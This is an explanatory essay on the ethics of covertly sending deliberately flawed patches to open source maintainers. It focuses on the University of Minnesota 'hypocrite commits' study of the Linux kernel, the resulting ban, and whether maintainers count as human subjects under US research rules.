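# Research ethics for studies that deceive open source maintainers

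## What do maintainers do, and what does research ethics normally require?

Anyone may read, copy and change the source code of open source software. Most projects develop it in public and accept changes from strangers. Maintainers, many of them unpaid volunteers, decide which changes go in. A change can introduce a security flaw, by accident or on purpose, so security researchers want to know how well maintainers catch the bad ones. Some have tested this by sending deceptive changes to real projects without telling anyone there about the study. The best-known attempt, on the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), led the kernel's developers to ban contributions from an entire university in 2021. Judging such studies requires knowing how a change gets into a project and what researchers ordinarily owe the people they study.

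### How a patch reaches users

A patch is a proposed change to a project's code, which a contributor sends to a maintainer for review. On GitHub and similar sites, it is usually called a pull request. Linux kernel developers still send patches by email, and *How the development process works*, in the kernel's documentation, describes the route a patch takes.

The contributor writes the change and posts it to the mailing list for the part of the kernel it touches. Developers on that list comment, and the contributor revises and resends. If the maintainer responsible for that subsystem (networking, say, or memory management) accepts the patch, it goes into the maintainer's own copy of the kernel source and into a combined copy, linux-next, where testers look for clashes with other pending work. Every two or three months, a "merge window" opens for about two weeks. Maintainers then ask Linus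 Torvalds, the only person who can merge changes into the main version, to pull in what they have collected. Six to ten weeks of fixes follow, and then a stable release, which may reach millions of users. Once a patch that fixes a significant bug is in the main version, the team that looks after older releases may copy it into those too.

Torvalds cannot read every change to the Linux kernel. A typical release contains about 13,000 changes, and during the merge window they arrive at nearly 1,000 a day. For one older release, 2.6.38, he personally chose 112 of more than 9,500 patches. The rest came through what kernel developers call the chain of trust. Torvalds trusts the subsystem maintainers not to send him bad patches, and they trust the people who look after smaller collections of code beneath them. The chain rarely has more than two or three links. People can still find problems at any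 later stage, but the closest reading of a small patch probably happens early, when a handful of people see it on a mailing list.

Maintainers judge a patch by its code and by what the contributor writes about it. The kernel's guide for contributors, reproduced in Mintlify's *Submitting patches*, asks them to describe the solution in technical detail, explain their choices, and sign off with a name and an email address. None of this establishes intent, since a patch that frees a block of memory too early looks the same whether its author was careless or hostile. A reviewer who has doubts therefore considers whether the contributor has fixed bugs before, whether anyone on the project knows them, and whether their explanation and answers to questions make sense. Someone prepared to lie can fake much of this. Minor fixes can also go through quickly, while large or controversial changes may take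 years, so a harmful change that passes for a small fix is likely to get less scrutiny.

Reviewers are also short of time. Most kernel maintainers have day jobs, according to the Linux kernel documentation, and the main mailing list can carry 500 messages a day. Other projects are under growing pressure too. In Axios' March 2026 article *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports of security flaws a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. One report can take a maintainer two to eight hours of unplanned work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, said that under 5% of reports in 2025 were legitimate. These figures concern bug reports rather than patches, but in many projects the same people read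 both, so a deceptive patch takes up some of their time even when they reject it.

### What researchers owe the people they study

US rules on research with people rest largely on the work of a national commission that Congress created in 1974. The commission's Belmont Report of April 1979, which the US health department (HHS) has put online as *Read the Belmont Report*, sets out three principles.

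Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves. The commission considered it disrespectful to withhold information that someone needs to make a considered judgment, unless there are compelling reasons to do so. A maintainer who receives a deceptive patch lacks the information needed to decide whether to accept the code and whether to take part in a study.

The commission treated beneficence as an obligation rather than a kindness. Researchers must do no harm, and must make the likely benefits as large and the likely harms as small as possible. They meet this obligation by comparing risks with benefits, giving special weight to risks to the subjects. They should also ask whether the study needs human subjects at all.

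Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. The commission warned against choosing people because they are easy to reach or manipulate, rather than for reasons related to the research question. Maintainers are very easy to reach because open projects publish an address for patches. A researcher can reply that a study of code review has to study code reviewers, and that better review would help maintainers too. Both points are fair, but they don't explain why the burden should fall on reviewers who never volunteered.

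The principle of respect for persons requires informed consent. The commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, meaning that people must learn what the study involves, understand it, and agree without coercion or undue influence. Consent usually takes the form of a document. Syracuse University's *HRPP Researcher FAQ* (2026), written for its staff and students, lists what federal regulations require in that document, including a statement that the study is research, its purpose and procedures, the foreseeable risks, a contact for questions, and an assurance that refusing or withdrawing carries no penalty.

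At a US university or similar institution, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) reviews studies involving human subjects before they start. It works under the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human subjects research, and must first settle the legal question of whether the regulation covers a project. If it does, the depth of review depends mainly on risk. Syracuse University tells its researchers that studies in certain low-risk categories are exempt from most requirements, but that only the IRB can decide whether a study qualifies. Other studies can go to a single reviewer if they pose no more than minimal risk, meaning harm no more likely or severe than in daily life or a routine examination. The rest go to a meeting of the board. The board must include at least one non-scientist and one member from outside the institution.

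The board can also waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, the research would be impracticable without the waiver, and the subjects get the relevant information afterwards where appropriate. Much of this system is American. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) note in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* that researchers in other countries may have no such board, or may be free to decide whether to consult one.

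The Belmont scheme fits computing research awkwardly, because the researcher often works on a machine and reaches people only through it. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally et al., 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapted the scheme to this setting by keeping its three principles and applying them more widely. The Common Rule first asks whether a study involves human subjects. *The Menlo Report* proposed asking instead whether the study could harm humans, subjects or not. This makes a large difference for a study of code review, because a bad patch that slipped through could hurt the software's users, who are not research subjects, more than it hurts the maintainer.

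The Menlo Report also added a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest. The principle was already implicit in beneficence, but the report treated it separately because computing research touches many laws, which may conflict between countries or depart from the public interest, and because the people affected are hard to identify. For compliance, researchers should find out which laws, contracts and other agreements apply to their work, and design the study to respect them. For transparency and accountability, they should be open about purposes, methods and risk assessments, document the ethical evaluation, and take responsibility for the consequences.

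Legal compliance needs careful attention when a study uses deception. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) argue in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that methods relying on false identities or false information may raise issues under fraud law. They argue that US security researchers have learned to deal with hacking and copyright law but have little guidance on fraud law.

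*The Menlo Report* has no legal force of its own. Sri Ramulu and colleagues call it the field's de facto reference on ethics, and add that the Department of Homeland Security has since marked it as archived without naming a replacement.

### Withholding, lying and concealing

Research ethics can permit deception. Some behavior changes as soon as people know what a researcher is looking for, and psychologists have long used deception to get around this. The main consideration is how much the subjects know, and Virginia Tech's *Guidance on Research that Involves Deception* (2024) has useful terms for this.

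With *incomplete disclosure*, people know they are in a study but do not know that the researcher is withholding information. Virginia Tech gives the example of volunteers who take two tests, one of them with background noise that the researcher plays. The researcher truthfully tells them that the study is about their test-taking abilities, but does not mention that it is also about the noise.

In *outright deception*, people know they are in a study, but the researcher tells them something false about it. For *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025), the researchers told participants that their pay depended on their performance, in order to create a sense of pressure. Everyone received $50, and a form afterwards explained the deception. Outright deception can be hard to distinguish from incomplete disclosure. In *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance*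 (2026), researchers told participants that a design exercise was meant to assess "utility and design preference", when the main measure was whether they complied with copyright law. That could be called either withholding information or lying. In either case, the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and they could withdraw their data once they knew the truth.

In *covert deception*, people do not know that there is a study. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), researchers sent simulated phishing emails (messages that try to trick the reader into a harmful click) to a company's employees without announcing the study. They had a waiver of informed consent, and at the end they emailed everyone an explanation and allowed 60 days to opt out. The employees knew in general that they might receive simulated phishing at work, which makes the deception somewhat milder.

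A test of code review on unwitting maintainers is covert deception, because the maintainers do not know that a study exists. It nearly always involves lying as well, since the researcher has to present the harmful patch as an honest improvement. The researcher may also use an invented name, which Brigham Young University's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* counts as deception in itself. Such a test closely fits Xiao and colleagues' definition of deception in security research, in which a researcher makes a false or misleading statement to another party about identity, motives or method in order to gain information or access or to measure the response. Here the response is whether the maintainer accepts the patch.

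Concealing a study entirely removes safeguards that milder forms of deception leave in place. The Belmont commission thought it often sufficient to tell people that they were joining a study and that some features of it would stay hidden until the end. People who were never invited can't agree to those terms or withdraw partway through. The commission also held that incomplete disclosure is justified only if it is truly necessary to the research, the undisclosed risks to subjects are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing subjects where appropriate. It said researchers should always answer direct questions about the research truthfully. If a maintainer asks why a patch handles memory in an odd way, they are unknowingly asking about the research, and a truthful answer would end the experiment.

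### How a commissioned penetration test differs

Security professionals routinely and legally deceive people at work. UK Government Security's *Penetration testing* defines a penetration test as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security, using the tools and techniques an adversary might use, to gain assurance about that system. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes overt tests, which the organization's IT staff know about and agree to, from covert tests, which they do not know about. Covert tests cost more and carry more risk, but they give a better picture of everyday security because administrators are not on heightened alert. Researchers who want to test code review unannounced have the same good reason for doing so.

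But in a covert test, upper management knows everything and has given permission. The people running the test agree on limits, such as stopping once they have shown that a certain kind of damage is possible. In a bulletin about the guide, NIST (2008) describes "rules of engagement", detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties set before the test begins. Some organizations also appoint a trusted third party, who knows about the test and can keep staff from responding as if the attack were real. In the British government's scheme for approved testers, set out in the *CHECK Scheme Standard* of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the customer is the organization that contracts for the test, and the testers attack the customer's own system.

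The IT staff in a covert penetration test may know as little as a maintainer does in a covert study, but in the test, somebody with authority over the system has accepted the risk and can call the test off. An open source project may have nobody in that position. Torvalds controls what enters the kernel's main version, but most of its maintainers have jobs elsewhere, and the people who would run a flawed release have not agreed to the risk.

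## What happened in the Linux kernel study?

In August 2020, two University of Minnesota researchers, PhD student Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, the professor in charge, began sending flawed patches to Linux kernel maintainers under false names. Nobody with authority over the kernel had agreed to the test or knew about it. Kernel developers already knew the researchers' group, which had contributed roughly 400 bug fixes since 2018, mostly as by-products of papers on finding bugs.

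### What Wu and Lu set out to show

Wu and Lu, in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, asked whether a malicious outsider could get security flaws into an open source project through small patches that look helpful. They used the term "hypocrite commit" for a patch that fixes a minor problem and in doing so introduces a much worse one. They gave three reasons to expect this to work. Open projects take patches from anyone and tend not to check who sent them. Maintainers have too little time to accept patches that guard against flaws that do not exist yet. The kernel is so complex that a reviewer can easily miss how a few new lines interact with code elsewhere.

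Much of the paper did not require deceiving anyone. Wu and Lu examined past vulnerabilities that small patches had introduced, and they used about six years of kernel history to estimate how often reviewers miss such flaws. The live test was a proof of concept with three patches, enough to show that reviewers can miss them but not to estimate how often.

The researchers also advised open source projects to use better tools for testing patches, look more closely at unknown contributors, reward maintainers more, and add a line to their codes of conduct in which contributors promise not to introduce bugs on purpose. The study would have violated that line if the kernel had already adopted it.

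Wu and Lu described a procedure for keeping flawed code out of the kernel. They would email a patch, and as soon as a maintainer replied that it looked good, they would point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supply a correct one. The plan depended on a delay between a maintainer's approval and the code being applied. They reported that in all three cases maintainers had confirmed that they would not go ahead, and that none of the flawed patches had even become a Git commit (a recorded change in a project's history).

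The researchers acknowledged that the test would take volunteers' time. To limit this, they kept each patch under five lines and chose code with a real minor problem, so that the correct patches would do some good. They said they were studying the patching process rather than the people in it, and the university's IRB agreed that this was not human research.

### The patches of August 2020

The researchers published the emails the following April, in the University of Minnesota's *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the "Hypocrite Commits" Paper* (2021). They had sent five patches from two accounts, in the names of George Acosta and James Bond, though the paper had mentioned only three patches and one Gmail account. Four of the patches belonged to the study, and the paper left out one of those because it resembled others. The researchers said the fifth was a genuine fix sent from the wrong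 account by mistake.

The Technical Advisory Board of the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that supports kernel development, later investigated. In *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, board members Mason, Rostedt and colleagues (2021) found support for the researchers' claim that they had sent a fix from the wrong account by mistake, because the group had earlier sent a version of the same fix under a real name. The table combines the board's and the researchers' descriptions of the five patches.

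| Patch | False name and date | Flawed? | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup in firmware code | James Bond, August 4 | Not deliberately | Maintainer ignored it, since developers knew by then that the name was false | Never entered the kernel |
| Memory-leak fix in console code | James Bond, August 9 | Yes | Maintainers recognized a near-copy of a bad patch from 2019 | Rejected within hours |
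| Error message in a cryptography driver | George Acosta, August 20 | No, though the researchers had meant it to be | Maintainer applied it a week later | Entered the kernel |
| Error handling in a RapidIO driver | George Acosta, August 20 | Yes | Reviewer found other faults and suggested a rewrite | Sender never replied |
| Error handling in a flash-chip driver | James Bond, August 21 | Yes | Maintainer suggested a different approach | Sender called it a mistake and dropped it |

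Reviewers kept out all three deliberately flawed patches, but they did not always notice the planted flaw. They recognized the console patch because the kernel had accepted and then reverted almost the same change in 2019. According to the researchers, the reviewer of the RapidIO patch caught a different memory error and missed the planted one. The rewrite he proposed would probably have removed both errors, though he mentioned only the one he caught. The maintainer who reviewed the flash-chip patch questioned where the new lines belonged but did not notice that they were harmful.

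The board concluded that patch review had "worked as intended". That describes the outcome fairly, but a determined attacker would have fixed what the reviewers complained about and sent the patch again. The researchers stopped after the first round, so the test could not show whether a second version would have been approved. The test also gives little support to Wu and Lu's claim to have demonstrated that the attack was practical, since reviewers approved none of the flawed patches.

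The emails also don't show that the researchers followed the safeguard. In them, no researcher tells a maintainer that a patch was deliberately flawed, and no one provides a corrected patch. The closest case is the flash-chip driver. A day and a half after the maintainer commented, "James Bond" wrote that he had rechecked the patch and found it "meaningless", explained why, and apologized for the bother. The maintainer thanked him, and had no reason to think the patch was anything but an honest mistake.

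The cryptography patch is the most revealing case because a maintainer did approve it. His first reply said that he had already applied it, so there was no gap between approval and application, which the safeguard depended on. More than 18 hours later, "George Acosta" asked whether two of the calls were in the right order, and the maintainer answered that he didn't think it mattered. The researchers later explained that they had let the patch go ahead because further checking had shown it was valid. The board put this down to a kind of luck, since the researchers had tried to write a bad patch and failed because they misunderstood how that part of the kernel works. If they had understood it, flawed code would have been in the maintainer's copy of the kernel for most of a day before they replied, and their reply would not have told him to remove it.

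On August 27, while that patch was awaiting review, Wu wrote to the kernel developers under his own name to ask how they dealt with "bad" contributors who might hide security bugs in seemingly good patches. He did not mention that he and Lu were running such a test. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, replied that no development process could prevent human error. He said he did not trust contributors to always get things right, but did trust them to be around to fix what they got wrong. The cryptography maintainer applied the patch during this exchange. Wu and Lu later counted the exchange as reporting their findings to the community, but Wu had told developers only that such an attack was possible, not that one had just taken place.

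### Complaints in late 2020

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper in November 2020. According to the board's timeline, researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis raised concerns about its ethics on Twitter on November 22, and she and others wrote to the conference on December 1. In a comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one of the four researchers behind the complaint argued that wasting people's time without their consent is already harmful, and that the study had gone further by deceiving them.

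Lu's group published a clarification on December 15. The IRB's ruling appears to date from the same month, after the researchers had sent the patches. The paper stayed on the conference program. The board's timeline lists no response from kernel developers that winter. The complaints had gone to the conference, and the researchers had disguised the code in the paper's examples, so maintainers could not easily tell which patches the paper was about.

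### The April patches and the ban

On April 6, 2021, patches from the group began to arrive again. Their author, Aditya Pakki, had co-written earlier papers with Wu and Lu but not this one. He said the patches came from a new tool he had written to find bugs automatically. The patches were poor, and maintainers discussed one of them on the mailing list over the next two days. The discussion then stopped.

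On April 20, Kroah-Hartman told Pakki to stop submitting "known-invalid patches" (quoted in Fields, 2021). When someone asked for the background, another developer linked to Wu and Lu's paper and said that three of four accepted patches by Pakki had introduced security holes. Kroah-Hartman (2021) replied that everything the group had contributed needed to be removed because its behavior was intentional, malicious and "totally unethical".

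Pakki objected to "wild accusations that are bordering on slander". He admitted that his tool was not very good, said he had hoped for feedback, and said he would send no more patches because the kernel developers' attitude was intimidating to newcomers. Kroah-Hartman (2021) replied 19 minutes later that the group had already admitted to sending bad patches as an experiment, and that the new patches followed such different patterns that no intelligent tool could have produced them. He added that people who use such tools normally say so and ask whether the result is right, but Pakki had presented his patches as real fixes. Kroah-Hartman then banned all future contributions from the university and said he would remove its past ones. His email is dated April 21, but the board's timeline places it on April 20.

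Less than five hours after announcing the ban, he posted 190 patches to undo the university's earlier changes. The department's leaders said in a statement, which Meissner (2021) copied to a security mailing list, that they had learned that day about the details of the research.

Ts'o (2021), a longtime kernel developer and a member of the board, gave a justification on the mailing list for banning a whole university because of one research group. He argued that nothing at the university would stop someone from doing such work again, since its IRB believed the work fell outside its scope, and that a ban might therefore be the only right answer. The argument has some force as a way of getting the administration's attention, but the ban was weak protection for the kernel because the deceptive patches had come from Gmail accounts, which a ban on university addresses would not have blocked.

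The suspicion about Pakki's patches turned out to be mistaken. LWN, a news site on Linux development, reported that the attempt to submit deliberately bad code was not continuing, according to an excerpt in destinyland's Slashdot post, *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The university also maintained that Pakki had acted in good faith. Kroah-Hartman's suspicion was still understandable. Code does not reveal its author's intent, which was the weakness Wu and Lu had written about, and their study had left him little reason to give their colleague the benefit of the doubt.

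### Apology, demands and withdrawal

The Linux Foundation and the board wrote to the university on April 23. According to LWN, their demands included that the university fully disclose the flawed patches and withdraw the paper. The next day, Lu and two researchers from his group posted an open letter to the kernel mailing list. As quoted in Slashdot's *University of Minnesota Researchers Send Apology to Linux Kernel Mailing List*, they apologized for any harm they had done and called the study's method "inappropriate".

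In the part of the letter reproduced on LWN, the researchers also defended their group's other work, writing that the 190 patches then facing removal had nothing to do with the study and were, as far as they could tell, correct. They hesitated to identify the flawed patches because doing so would reveal the maintainers who had answered them. Developers had already found the email threads on April 21, so withholding this information no longer protected anyone's identity.

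Kroah-Hartman replied briefly, thanking the group and pointing to the actions listed in the Foundation's letter. It's FOSS quoted him as saying that the group and the university needed to take those actions to regain the community's trust. He wrote that there was nothing further to discuss until they did.

On April 25 the researchers began asking the maintainers for permission to publish their email threads. They withdrew the paper on April 26, a month before they were due to present it. On April 27 they released the emails, and the department sent the Foundation its formal response. These disclosures may not have been a proper debriefing, but they gave the maintainers the information they needed to finish checking the group's work.

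### What the board's review found

The board published its report on May 5. Developers had re-reviewed 435 commits, including those the group's members had made from other addresses. The board sorted them as follows.

| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Already fixed or reverted by other developers | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code they changed was gone | 12 |
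| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Incorrect, and reverted at the author's request | 1 |

About 80% of the 435 commits were correct. The 39 that needed fixing include the cryptography patch from "George Acosta", which the board marked as an attempted hypocrite commit, although it called the change valid elsewhere in the report. Without that patch, 64 of the commits, or about 15%, had been faulty at some point. Judging whether that is high would require a figure for comparable contributors. The faults themselves were not evidence of sabotage, and LWN observed that almost all of the group's patches addressed a real problem, though often an obscure one.

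The commit reverted at its author's request was Pakki's, dated April 6, 2021. So a faulty patch sent in good faith entered the kernel that spring, although none of the deliberately flawed patches had entered it the previous summer.

The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) accepted the findings as comprehensive but also named a visiting student who had sent four patches for bugs found by a tool. Maintainers had accepted none of these patches. The university also stated that Lu's group had tried nothing similar on any other open source project.

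### Did a test patch enter the kernel?

The public statements conflict on whether any of the test patches entered the kernel. Wu and Lu had written that their flawed patches stayed in email and never became commits, and they presented the cryptography patch as one of them. In its statement confirming the board's findings, the university said that all four test patches "were stopped before making it past the review stage". Twelve days earlier, the researchers had said in their own disclosure that one of the patches had gone into the kernel. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reported that none of the buggy code had reached the main kernel.

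The kernel's history includes the cryptography patch as a commit under the name George Acosta, and the maintainer wrote in the email thread that he had applied it. So one test patch did enter the kernel, and the university's statement is wrong on that point. The patch was harmless, though, so TechRadar's narrower claim about buggy code is correct. The university mentioned in passing that one of the four patches was valid, which may explain the discrepancy.

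The paper is still misleading. Its readers would have taken the cryptography patch for a successful example of a hidden flaw that the researchers had stopped in time. The board could not understand why Wu and Lu had described the patch as incorrect, and the two researchers conceded in their disclosure that the paper should have explained that it was correct. Kroah-Hartman asked for the patch to be removed on April 28, 2021, only because kernel rules do not allow contributions under a false name.

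### What the study cost

The test took fairly little time, as a handful of people read and answered four short patches. The board was angrier that the reviewer of the RapidIO patch had taken its sender for a beginner and tried to teach him how to fix it, while the researchers knew all along that the patch was bad. The board found it "especially hurtful" that an educational institution had wasted someone's effort to teach.

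The review that followed was far larger. The board thanked 85 developers, by one LWN reader's count, and TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* gave a similar figure. The board counted commits, not hours, but even at an assumed 15 minutes each, checking 435 commits would take about 109 hours, not including the time to write replacements for the faulty ones. The developers had other work to do, and most of the commits they checked were fine.

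Some of this burden came from the kernel developers' own response. One commenter on LWN complained that Kroah-Hartman had gone on an angry rant and unilaterally loaded other maintainers with work, when he could have taken his suspicions to the board. Another replied that a project's first duty is to its users, and that anything suspicious should be removed until someone has cleared it. The second commenter makes the better case on whether a review was needed, because on April 21 nobody outside the group knew how many deceptive patches there were, and developers had just heard that some of Pakki's patches contained security holes. The same argument is a weaker justification for announcing the conclusion before the review began.

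Apart from the cryptography patch, the good fixes came under suspicion but stayed in the kernel, so old bugs mostly did not return to harm users. Ts'o explained on LWN that each removal Kroah-Hartman proposed went through ordinary review, and that Kroah-Hartman dropped the removal if the original patch proved valid. In late April LWN's editor counted 42 removals still planned. The board put the number at 39 in May, and TechRadar later reported a final count of 37. Where a faulty patch had tried to fix a real problem, developers wrote a correct replacement.

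The people who had done that work suffered more. The ban covered everyone at the university, including students with no connection to Lu's group. Pakki had to answer a public accusation of malice over an experiment he had not authored, and he stopped contributing. The review extended to Wenwen Wang, a former group member who had moved to another university, and to nine commits made between 2006 and 2013 by people with Minnesota addresses, long before the group existed.

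The removal notices made matters worse by stating that commits from the university's addresses had been submitted in "bad faith". On April 22, Cook (2021) wrote on behalf of the board that the vast majority of the patches seemed to be in good faith, but Kroah-Hartman was still using the notice on April 29. Another developer, Machek (2021), pointed this out after the report was released. He wrote that the university had not deceived anyone in 2021 and asked whether the kernel developers owed an apology too. Cook agreed that the wording was "sub-optimal" and drafted a version that separated deliberate flaws from honest mistakes, but he left any apology to Kroah-Hartman. Machek added that Kroah-Hartman had been unnecessarily harsh in answering the researchers' apology.

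Torvalds was calmer. He told the news site iTWire, in remarks quoted on LWN, that he didn't think it had been a huge deal technically, but that people were angry and it was "obviously a breach of trust".

### How relations recovered

The board wanted the university to return to kernel work. It recommended that the university improve the quality of its patches, ideally by appointing at least one experienced developer to check them before submission, as many companies do. The board offered to help find a suitable reviewer and warned that until an internal review process was in place, patches from Minnesota would "continue to find a chilly reception". It also said it would work with researchers on a guide to good practice.

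This remedy suited the April patches better than the deception. An experienced developer would probably have caught Pakki's mistakes, but Wu and Lu had made theirs on purpose. The board hoped such a developer would also have talked Wu and Lu out of the study at the start.

The Foundation met with the university on May 6. Three days later, Cook accepted the renewed apology on the mailing list. He thanked the group for its earlier bug fixes and said that few researchers who study the kernel send any. He wrote that the two sides now agreed on creating ways to mentor researchers, both inside the group and in public, and that the kernel developers would keep the university informed as their plans developed.

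It is unclear whether Kroah-Hartman ever formally lifted the ban. Neither the board nor Cook announced an end to it. The board had set a condition for restoring trust, but gave no date or procedure for deciding when the university had met it. The University of Minnesota's list of official documents on the affair ends with its statement of May 9, 2021, and includes no notice that the ban was over, although the two sides were cooperating again by then.

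## Are maintainers human subjects?

Wu and Lu did not consult the University of Minnesota's IRB before they sent their patches. A post on the blog Technical Safeer (2021) summarizes an FAQ in which they said they did not regard the project as human research. The Common Rule's requirements for consent and review applied only if they were wrong. In that case, they had experimented on people without their consent or the IRB's approval.

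### What the Minnesota board decided

The issue came up in November 2020, when one of the authors announced the accepted paper on Twitter. Asked about IRB approval, the author answered, "No, we did not," and added that this was "a regular bug-patching process", except that the team had split the patching of a bug into two steps. Linderud and Torres-Arias quoted this reply in their complaint to the conference, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, which Sarah Jamie Lewis and René Mayrhofer also signed. The four disagreed with the author, saying that the researchers had experimented on human subjects, namely open source developers.

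The conference's program chairs then asked the authors to take the matter to their IRB. According to a statement the following May (IEEE S&P, 2021), the authors filed a form asking for a determination, and the board ruled that the study was not human subjects research and so lay outside its jurisdiction. The chairs and reviewers discussed the paper again and kept it. The chairs later called their request a mistake, because researchers should get such a ruling before running an experiment.

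By December the patches were nearly four months old, which limited what the board could do. Under the University of Minnesota's *Investigator Manual* (2017), as revised in October 2025, the IRB will not review or approve research that has already taken place. If the same rule held in 2020, the board could classify the study but not change it. Finding that it was human research would also have meant that the researchers had already broken the university's rules.

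Wu and Lu wrote that the board had reviewed the experiment's procedures. But when the program committee read the IRB documents in the spring of 2021, it found potential problems in how Wu and Lu had described the experiments and concluded that they had given the board too little detail. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how the board would have classified the study if it had seen a full description.

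Wu and Lu also called the result an "exempt letter", which confuses two different findings. Exempt research still involves human subjects. The College of St. Scholastica's *SOP #10 Exempt Determination Review*, for example, keeps exempt studies under the IRB's oversight and requires researchers to submit proposed changes and report noncompliance. The regulation does not apply to a study that is not human research. The record supports "not human research", since the program committee, Sri Ramulu and colleagues, and Wu and Lu themselves all described the board's ruling that way. Wu and Lu probably meant "exempt" in the everyday sense of not needing review.

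Critics of the study made a similar mistake. Wheeler (2021), in *Malicious commits to Linux kernel as part of university study*, complained that the researchers had run their experiment before consulting the IRB and, in effect, that the IRB "then approved" it anyway. The first complaint was correct, but the board had found that it had no authority over the study, so it had not approved anything. The department's leaders, Heimdahl and Terveen (2021), used the same word in *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research*, where they promised to investigate how the research method "was approved".

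Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University* reported the foundation's demand that future IRB reviews of "experiments on people" normally ensure those people's consent. A board that does not regard a test of code review as an experiment on people would never consider whether to require consent.

In a comment on LWN on May 7, 2021, after the affair became public, Ts'o wrote that the university was still denying that the study was human subjects research, and that it almost had to. He said a grant from the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, had paid for the work, so an admission could have put the IRB in trouble and the grant money at risk. This is a guess about the university's motive, and whether the ruling was correct depends on the wording of the regulation, not on motive.

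### The definition, clause by clause

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines the Common Rule's terms. A human subject is a living individual "about whom" an investigator conducting research either (1) obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyzes it, or (2) obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information. The definition also covers biological samples, which are irrelevant here. The table applies each part to a maintainer who reviews a deceptive patch.

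| Part of the definition | In the kernel study | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A living individual | A named maintainer answering email | Yes |
| An investigator, professional or student, conducting research | A professor and a PhD student testing an attack for a conference paper | Yes |
| Interaction, which includes communication | An exchange of emails about the patch | Yes |
| Intervention, which includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes | A patch with a planted flaw, sent for review | Yes |
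| Use, study or analysis of the information | Replies presented as evidence that the attack works | Yes |
| Identifiable private information (an alternative to interaction or intervention) | Names and comments on public mailing lists | Identifiable, but probably not private |
| Information "about" the individual | Whether the reviewer noticed the flaw | Disputed |

Testing only three patches makes the study weak research, but it still counts as research under the regulation, which defines the term as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. The definition expressly includes development and testing, and Wu and Lu drew recommendations for open source projects in general.

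The author's description of the study as regular bug-patching fails for a similar reason. An ordinary contributor emails a maintainer to get a fix accepted, whereas Wu and Lu planted flaws to see what maintainers would do. That purpose makes the patch a manipulation "performed for research purposes".

The authors' claim to have collected no personal data is more serious, but it addresses only one of the definition's two alternatives, the one about identifiable private information. The regulation treats information as private if people gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to be made public, or if it concerns behavior in a setting where they can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording. Kernel mailing lists are public and archived, so the authors were probably right that they had gathered nothing private. But the definition joins its alternatives with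 "or", so a study needs to meet only one of them. Lehigh University advises researchers that obtaining data through interaction with an individual for research purposes is human subjects research even when the data are neither private nor identifiable.

Lehigh's version is a little too broad, however, because it leaves out the words "about whom". Those words are the authors' best defense.

### A process or a person?

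People often give researchers information that is not about themselves. Suppose a researcher emails a maintainer to ask how many patches the project received last month. The researcher has interacted with a living individual for research purposes, but the answer is about the project. Without the words "about whom" in the definition of a human subject, that email would be classified the same way as a psychology experiment. Wu and Lu claimed to study the patching process rather than the people in it, which would put their test in the same class as the email.

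The researchers' critics answered that the process consists of people. In the Linux Foundation's letter to the university, as quoted by Technical Safeer, senior vice president Mike Dolan called people "an integral part of the software review and development process" and said kernel developers "are not test subjects". People are integral to that process, but this doesn't quite answer the researchers' argument, since people are also integral to the process that produces the monthly count of patches. Whether maintainers were human subjects depends on what information the researchers sought.

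Pakki's patches of April 2021 also came from research and led to emails with maintainers, but that research was on his bug-finding tool. A maintainer who replied that one of those patches was wrong gave Pakki information about the code and, indirectly, about the tool. In the hypocrite-commit test, the researchers already knew that the code was wrong, or thought they did, so they could learn from a reply only whether the maintainer had noticed.

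A maintainer's response to a misleading patch is information about a person in any ordinary sense, because it records what a named individual decided at a particular time. Wu and Lu also expected the attack to work partly because of facts about people, such as reviewers' lack of time. A researcher who sent actors with invented symptoms to doctors could equally claim to be studying the diagnostic process, but each result would still be a doctor's diagnosis.

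A study can't fall outside the Common Rule's definition of human subjects research just because its conclusions are general. The researchers could argue that they never meant to draw conclusions about any one maintainer, and that the paper did not name those who answered. But the rule covers research only if it aims at generalizable knowledge, so nearly every study it regulates ends with a conclusion about something wider than its subjects. If a general conclusion were enough to exclude a study, the rule would cover little.

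The researchers' own behavior also suggests that the maintainers were human subjects. They at first held back the flawed patches to protect the maintainers who had replied, which would seem unnecessary if the emails contained information only about a process. In the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), they also apologized for making the community "a subject of our research", although an apology is not a legal concession.

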